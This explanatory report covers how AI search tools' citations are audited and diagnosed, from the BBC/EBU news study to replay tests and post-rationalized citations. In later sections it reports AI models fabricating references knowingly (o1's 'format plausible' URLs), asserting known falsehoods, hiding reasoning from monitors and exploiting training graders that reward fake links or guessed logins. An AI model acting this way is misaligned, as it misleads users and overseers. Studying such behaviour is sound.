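Automatic judging gets harder as AI search tools improve. Suppose 2% of a tool's claims lack support, and an automatic judge flags all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the supported claims. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 200 correctly and 294 by mistake, so about 60% of its warnings are false. The same judge would be much more useful for a tool with a 30% error rate.

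### News answers judged by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied AI assistants' answers to news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They rated whole answers instead of counting claims, but they also assessed whether the sources supported the claims.

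The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, missing sources, and claims credited to a source the reader couldn't verify. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate would have been 18%.

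Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made an incorrect or unverifiable statement about its sources, usually by crediting a news organization without linking to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this error. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and BBC/EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to follow the request without doing so. Users who don't name a news organization might see this error less often.

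Crawler blocks probably don't explain these errors, at least on the broadcasters' own sites. Many broadcasters normally block AI tools, but they removed the blocks for the test. For the same reason, the study can't show how the assistants handle a broadcaster's reporting when they have to find it elsewhere.

The journalists also caught errors that a simple test of support would miss:

- Copilot answered a question about bird flu by reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The BBC article it cited was from 2006.
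- Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the opinion that the AI revolution wouldn't have happened without Nvidia. VRT was quoting an economist.
- Perplexity used a satirical column as a source for a statement about Tesla drivers at left-wing family dinners, without mentioning that it was satire.

The omission of the economist's name resembles the invented case of Joan Marsh, whose column led to her being credited with her opponents' argument. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit also lists incorrect attribution of syndicated content as a separate type of error, which neither citation recall nor citation precision would detect.

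The broadcasters weren't neutral, since they were judging how AI companies treated their own journalism and used their report to ask regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names helped keep the comparison fair, and project teams rechecked every significant problem. But neither step would correct for a tendency to judge all the assistants too strictly.

The assistants seemed to be improving. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in a December 2024 test to 37% in the second round. The share of Copilot's answers with sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The comparison is rough because the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and the first included some paid versions.

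The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still relying on the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish readership research organization repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

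Frequent repeats would be expensive with this method, because a single answer could take a journalist several hours to check.

### Which rates can be compared

The headline figures from these audits count different things:

| Audit | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | Claims without consistent support from the cited pages | 11% |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | Overviews with at least one such claim | 58% |
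| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | Statements without support | About 30% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | Responses with at least one such statement | Nearly half |
| BBC/EBU, four assistants | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Claims in research reports without support | 52% |

The 30% for GPT-4o is a share of statements, while the 31% for the news assistants is a share of whole answers. Only rates with the same unit are worth comparing, and even then the choice of unit can reverse the ranking. AI Overviews did better than GPT-4o by claim but worse by response.

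Longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim. The average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only 22% of 13-claim overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹³). The actual share was 42%, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some overviews.

Rates per claim are still hard to compare. The 11% comes from trending searches in 2026 and a test that accepted any cited page, whereas the 30% comes from medical questions and an older model. The 52% comes from long research reports judged by a different model. Some of the gap between 11% and 30% may reflect progress, but the audits don't measure how much.

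### One unsupported claim with four possible causes

An audit compares the finished answer with the cited page as it looks on the day of the check. Suppose an auditor finds the claim "Redline cut a tenth of its rural routes last year" with a link to the *Courier*, opens the article and reads that it was Hartwell. At least four different faults could have produced that result:

| Cause | What happened before the auditor arrived |
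|---|---|
| A bad chunk | The model received the sentence about "the company" with only Redline's name attached |
| A changed page | The *Courier* first printed the wrong company's name and corrected it after the crawler's visit |
| A shifted marker | The model cited a council report on Redline's own cuts, and the software linked to the *Courier* instead |
| The model's own addition | The model had the whole article but wrote Redline anyway |

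The auditor would label all four "incorrect". In the second and third cases, the model's claim matched its source, and in the third the claim may also be true.

Separating omissions from contradictions only slightly narrows the possible causes of an unsupported claim. A fact the model recalled from its training will often appear as an omission, but so will a fact the publisher has deleted or one from a page the auditor's software couldn't read. In the sample from *Does the Citation Matter?*, about 12% of the pages that AI Overviews cited were unreadable, even with videos excluded.

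Xu and colleagues could identify a likely cause for the failures on weather claims because forecasts change by the hour and nearly all those failures followed the same pattern. A single wrong sentence about a bus company shows no such pattern, so to find the cause an auditor would need the text the model received and the citation marker it wrote.

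## Telling a system fault from a model's choice

The auditor who found the wrong company's name beside a link to the *Courier* had four possible explanations but only the finished answer as evidence. If the AI company has kept the search results, the prompt and the model's raw output, an investigator with access to them can check each stage of the pipeline in turn to see where the citation went wrong.

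### Five questions to ask in order

The investigator should first compare the link on the screen with the marker or address in the raw output, in case the software changed it. Five questions then separate most of the remaining causes:

1. Did the tool retrieve the cited address?
2. Did it open the page?
3. Did the passage that reached the model support the claim?
4. Does the error disappear when the model receives the right passage?
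5. Did the model have a sign of failure, such as an error message, and cite the page anyway?

An investigator can answer the first three questions from good logs. To answer the fourth, the investigator has to rerun the same model with the same question and instructions, changing only the passage. Answers vary between runs, so one replay isn't enough. Suppose the model names Redline in 16 of 20 replays with the original passage, but in only 1 of 20 after the investigator adds the paragraph about Hartwell. The missing paragraph then explains nearly all of the error. If the model still named Redline in 14 of 20 replays with the paragraph added, most of the error would come from the model misreading text it had in full.

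A model given the correct link to a source can still cite it incorrectly. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* describes how Anthropic's lawyers gave Claude the correct link to a statistics article and asked for a legal citation. Claude got the link, the journal and the year right but made up the article's title and authors. If Claude never opened the page, it lacked the information it needed, and a fair replay would include the article's first page.

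The fifth question comes closest to testing for intent.

### Five cases

The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Retrieved? | Opened? | Did the passage support the claim? | Does the right passage remove the error? | Sign of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer credits the portal with the *Courier*'s reporting | Yes | Yes | It supported the facts, but not the credit | Probably | Only if the reprint names the *Courier* |
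| A snippet reads "Routes 4 and 9 will close"; the page adds "if the subsidy ends" | Yes | No | Apparently | Yes | Only if the prompt labels it as an extract |
| The answer links to a *Courier* address that never existed | No | No | There was no passage | Usually | Perhaps a failed search |
| A chunk about "the company" carries only Redline's name | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No |
| The *Courier*'s site refuses access, and the answer cites the article anyway | Yes | No | There was no passage | Probably | Yes |

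The reprint error may not be purely a retrieval fault. Many reprints credit the original newspaper in a line at the top or bottom. If the software cut that line off, the model could not have identified the *Courier* as the source. If the line reached the model and the answer still credited the portal, the model failed to use it.

In the snippet and chunk cases, the model's claim matches the text it received. The fault is treating a fragment as the whole page.

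The log shows that the model didn't copy the nonexistent address from a search result, but not whether the model mistook it for a real one. Rao and colleagues had no such log for the four OpenAI models whose dead links all lacked an archive record.

The refused page is the only case where the model certainly had a warning. Suppose the tool finds the *Courier*'s address, requests the article and gets the message "access denied", and the model then writes, "The *Courier* reports that Redline cut a tenth of its rural routes." Replaying the question with the full article would probably fix this answer too, because the model would have the information it was missing. The fourth question can therefore show what the model lacked, but not whether its mistake was honest.

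Even an error message doesn't prove that the model chose to cite the wrong source. In a long research session, the message may come thousands of words before the citation, and the model may have lost track of it. GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that a link checker had plainly flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after its corrections. Rao and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the tool, which is likelier than deception because a model trying to pass off fake links would gain nothing by resubmitting them to the checker.

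An investigator can test whether the model overlooked the error message by moving the message to the end of the prompt. If the model then reports that it couldn't open the page, it probably overlooked the message in its original position. If it still cites the page as though it had read it, oversight is a much less likely explanation.

### Whether the cited page influenced the answer

A page can support a claim that the model would have made without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore separate a correct citation from a faithful one. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

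- the model received the document
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. One model reads the answer on a page and cites that page. Another recalls "Berlin" from its training and then looks for a page that supports it. Both produce the same sentence with the same link. Researchers call the second model's behavior post-rationalization.

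Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations, would cite a document just because it contained matching words. They asked the model questions that real users had typed into a search engine, and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone adds no evidence, so a model that cites the altered document for it may just be matching words.

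The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. How often it cited the altered document depended on the kind of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% figure for random documents is the clearest evidence of word matching, because those documents have no other connection with the answer. The higher figures are harder to interpret, because a passage about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end may look like reasonable support. The abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure comes from documents the researchers altered, so it isn't the rate for ordinary answers.

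Cohere's prompt format may also contribute to the post-rationalization. It has the model write its answer without citations and then again with them, so the model always adds its links to a finished text. Any post-rationalization that this format causes results from Cohere's design.

A post-rationalized citation is not necessarily dishonest. A librarian who already knows the capital of Germany might hand over an atlas to support the answer, and the atlas would still be a good source.

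The same method would work on the *Courier* article. An investigator could change "a tenth" to "a fifth" in the copy the model receives. If the answer still gives "a tenth" and cites the article, the figure came from somewhere else.

### Pages visited and pages cited

The opposite problem occurs when a tool uses a page but doesn't cite it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in the tools' search logs with the pages cited in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' responses to the same question. All the models had web search available.

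| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues call the difference between the two lists an attribution gap and treat it as a measure of exploitation. That is a strong reading of the data, because they counted every page in a log as relevant, assuming the company had already removed the irrelevant ones. A search may return ten pages with only three of them useful, and leaving out the other seven doesn't deny anyone deserved credit. Gemini's 92% may also be too high, because the researchers counted only references in the text of an answer, while Google's interface could return its sources as separate data.

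The diagnosis is also difficult because the logs may be incomplete. GPT-4o seems to cite nearly everything it reads, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removes uncited pages from the log before sharing it. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations weren't in its log. Either OpenAI had chosen to leave out pages the model really used, or the model had written those addresses from memory and possibly invented them. Nobody can tell which from a shortened log, so even the first of the five questions needs a complete record.

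### Tracing research agents' errors to a stage

Deep research agents leave longer records, so their errors are easier to diagnose. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 difficult tasks in two software frameworks, 2,790 runs in all. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as searching or comparing candidates. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the record.

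The experts marked an error in 2.9% of the stretches devoted to retrieval, compared with 60.5% of those where the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer, and 51.8% of those where it wrote the final answer.

These figures seem to put the fault with the model rather than the search software, partly because of how Wang and colleagues defined an error. They didn't count a failed search as an error in itself, but they did count any later step that relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment. If a search returned only the portal's reprint and the agent credited the portal, the experts might have marked the final answer as an error and left the search unmarked. The rates show where agents commit themselves to mistakes, which can be well after the original cause.

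In one run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking most of the clues. Later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. When other models audited the run without a structured method, most noticed that the agent had confused the winner with the loser but missed that it had settled on a match too early. An investigator who stops at the first visible contradiction could make the same mistake. Nothing in the run suggests deception, since the agent had the relevant facts and mixed them up.

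A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound process either. The experts found at least one error in 36.9% of the successful runs.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, distinguished two faults that an ordinary audit treats as one. When the cited page didn't support a claim, their software searched everything else the agent had retrieved. If another page supported the claim, the agent had the evidence and attached the wrong link. If no page did, the researchers called the claim a fabrication.

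| Agent | Support on another retrieved page | No support on any retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Grok | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Salesforce | 21.4% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the claims the researchers checked. Salesforce's agent made up relatively little but often linked to the wrong page, which might be fixed by better tracking of which page each claim came from. OpenAI's agent linked to the wrong page less often but made up more.

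The rates are too high to represent ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The "fabrication" category includes deliberate inventions, but also true facts from parametric memory and facts from pages that the company's interface didn't show. The study leaves out search engine faults, so it can't be used to tell whether an original article was missing from the index.

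### Reasoning records about references

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning occasionally includes something close to an admission that the model is making up a source. The best-known example is in the *o1 System Card*, which OpenAI published in September 2024 with an early version of its o1 model. A user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references, but the model had no web access. Its reasoning included the words "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", and its answer gave a dozen references that didn't exist, without any warning.

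OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to look for such cases in about 102,000 reasoning records from made-up prompts. GPT-4o flagged 389 of them (0.38%) as "intentional hallucinations", meaning the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. Most involved requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources.

The rate is low partly because few people ask a chatbot for references. If 1% of prompts had asked for references and all 389 cases came from those prompts, the rate among them would be 38%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual percentage. Its monitor may also have missed cases, since it was only 92% accurate on a small test set.

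Three months later, OpenAI (2024) reported a rate of 0.04% for the full version of o1, again mostly for references. The improvement may be real, but the December card also uses different categories for the flagged answers, and one passage still says they came from the early version.

People disagree about whether the brownie links count as deception. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive?*, one commenter pointed out that language models remember many web addresses without searching. The baking site in the first link exists and has many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the page as real when the commenter asked about the address. On this view, o1 may have believed the link was good.

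This is a fair objection to calling the link a lie, but it doesn't excuse the answer. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve the address, but it didn't tell the user. It presented a guess as a reference, even if it expected the guess to be right.

Evidence about models from 2026 is less specific to citations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of these tests, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote fake tool results as though a database had returned them. When Onweller and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a search tool, nearly all of its links worked. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a model can cite real pages reliably when its tools work and still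 invent results when a tool is missing.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more willing to assert things it knew to be false when a developer's instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.1 stuck to its beliefs 85% of the time on a test that pressures models to contradict them, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 5.

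Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. The examples in the same review include the model being aware that it was fabricating something and continuing anyway. That is the mismatch that defines model intent, and this evidence for it doesn't depend on what the model wrote. However, the review describes fabrication in general, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with references.

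### How far to trust written reasoning

An admission in a reasoning record is better evidence than the lack of one. When a model writes that it can't retrieve an address and then supplies one, the information that it couldn't retrieve the address was clearly present while it prepared the answer. If the record contains no such remark, the model may have detected no problem, or the record may be incomplete. OpenAI warned in both o1 system cards that written reasoning may not be a complete or accurate account of what a model does.

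Newer models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a 2026 model's reasoning shows no sign of inventing a reference, that is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it would otherwise be, though neither finding means that these models hide invented references.

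Outsiders may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a separate model summarizes the agent's reasoning in ChatGPT. If the agent wrote "the *Courier* page didn't open" and the summary left this out, a user would see no sign of the failure. The summary could also overstate a doubt. Anyone accusing a model of dishonesty should start from the original reasoning and check it against the tool's log of which pages opened.

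### Training that rewards citations

A model can learn to invent references without anything resembling a plan. Suppose that during training a grader gives one point for an answer with a source and 0.2 points for an honest statement that the model couldn't find one. If the grader opens a link and finds that it's fake, the answer loses a point. When the grader opens only 10% of links, an answer with an invented link earns on average:

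0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Inventing a link therefore earns four times as much reward as being honest. The grader would have to open 40% of the links for the two strategies to earn the same reward. These numbers are made up, but the incentive exists whenever a fake link is likely to pass.

The evidence that this happens with citations is indirect. OpenAI suggested in the o1 cards that rewarding models for satisfying users might lead to overly agreeable or inaccurate answers, and its monitor found no case of o1 deceiving users except to satisfy a request. The LessWrong review describes a closer parallel at Anthropic, reporting that about half of the environments that trained Mythos 5.1 to use a computer either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opportunity for it. Some rewarded guessing login details, and the habit spread to other situations. Guessing login details is similar to guessing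 a web address, since the model fills a gap with something that looks right.

Penalizing a model every time it makes something up could also make it too cautious. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini's agent rejected none of the unanswerable questions.

Tracing a fabricated link to training doesn't show whether the model was dishonest. Training might produce a model that can't distinguish a remembered address from an invented one, or one that detects the difference and supplies the link anyway because doing so scored higher. Both models would have the same training history and incentives, so only evidence about whether the model detected the difference could tell them apart.

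### When the company decides and the model doesn't know

Perplexity's intentions are separate from its model's. If the company used undeclared crawlers or bought copied search results, as Cloudflare and Reddit allege, someone there or at one of its suppliers arranged it. The model may have received only a passage with an address attached, so its citation could be honest even if the company got the text dishonestly.

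Well-intentioned design decisions can also change citations. OpenAI's system card describes a safeguard that prevents its deep research agent from constructing web addresses and navigating to them. The safeguard is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which text on a web page is written to take control of the model. It may also keep some invented addresses out of reports, since the agent can't visit pages it has made up. But it could stop the agent from testing an address it remembers correctly. A user who sees only the report can't tell that a security rule influenced its links.

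In other cases, the company and the model both contribute. Suppose a developer's instructions require at least three sources for every answer. The search finds two, and the model adds a third from memory. The developer's instruction encouraged this, though the developer probably didn't want a fake source. The model may or may not have registered that the third source was unverified. Mythos 5.1 is willing to go along with false but seemingly harmless claims, which suggests that such instructions could lead a model to write something it internally represents as untrue. The fault would then lie in both the instruction and the model's training, and the company may have controlled both.

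### One category or two

There is a good case for treating all wrong citations as design faults. A fake link misleads readers equally whether or not the model detected that it was fake. The same repair often works in both cases, because software can reject unvisited addresses regardless of why the model wrote them. Strauss and colleagues found that, for the same questions, an extra page in the search log led to between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. They attribute the range to how companies design retrieval. Calling a model dishonest can also shift attention from the people who chose its training, tools and instructions.

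The argument for treating dishonesty as a separate category is that checking addresses and improving retrieval would miss some errors. A model that knowingly cites a page for something the page doesn't contain can use an address the tool opened, so the link passes every address check. Better retrieval would leave fewer gaps in what the model finds, but the model might still cover up those that remain. The same tendency could appear outside search, for example when a model reports the result of a test it never ran. A company that classifies such cases as "broken links" may fix the links without correcting the tendency.

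These arguments are compatible, because one is mainly about who should fix the problem and the other about what is wrong. The company is responsible for the repair in every case. Calling the model dishonest should require more evidence: a warning reached the model, its reasoning or internal activity registered the warning, and the answer still presented the citation as sound. The brownie links nearly meet that standard, although the model may have expected its guesses to be right. A reprint with no credit line, or a chunk with the wrong company's name on it, falls far short of it.
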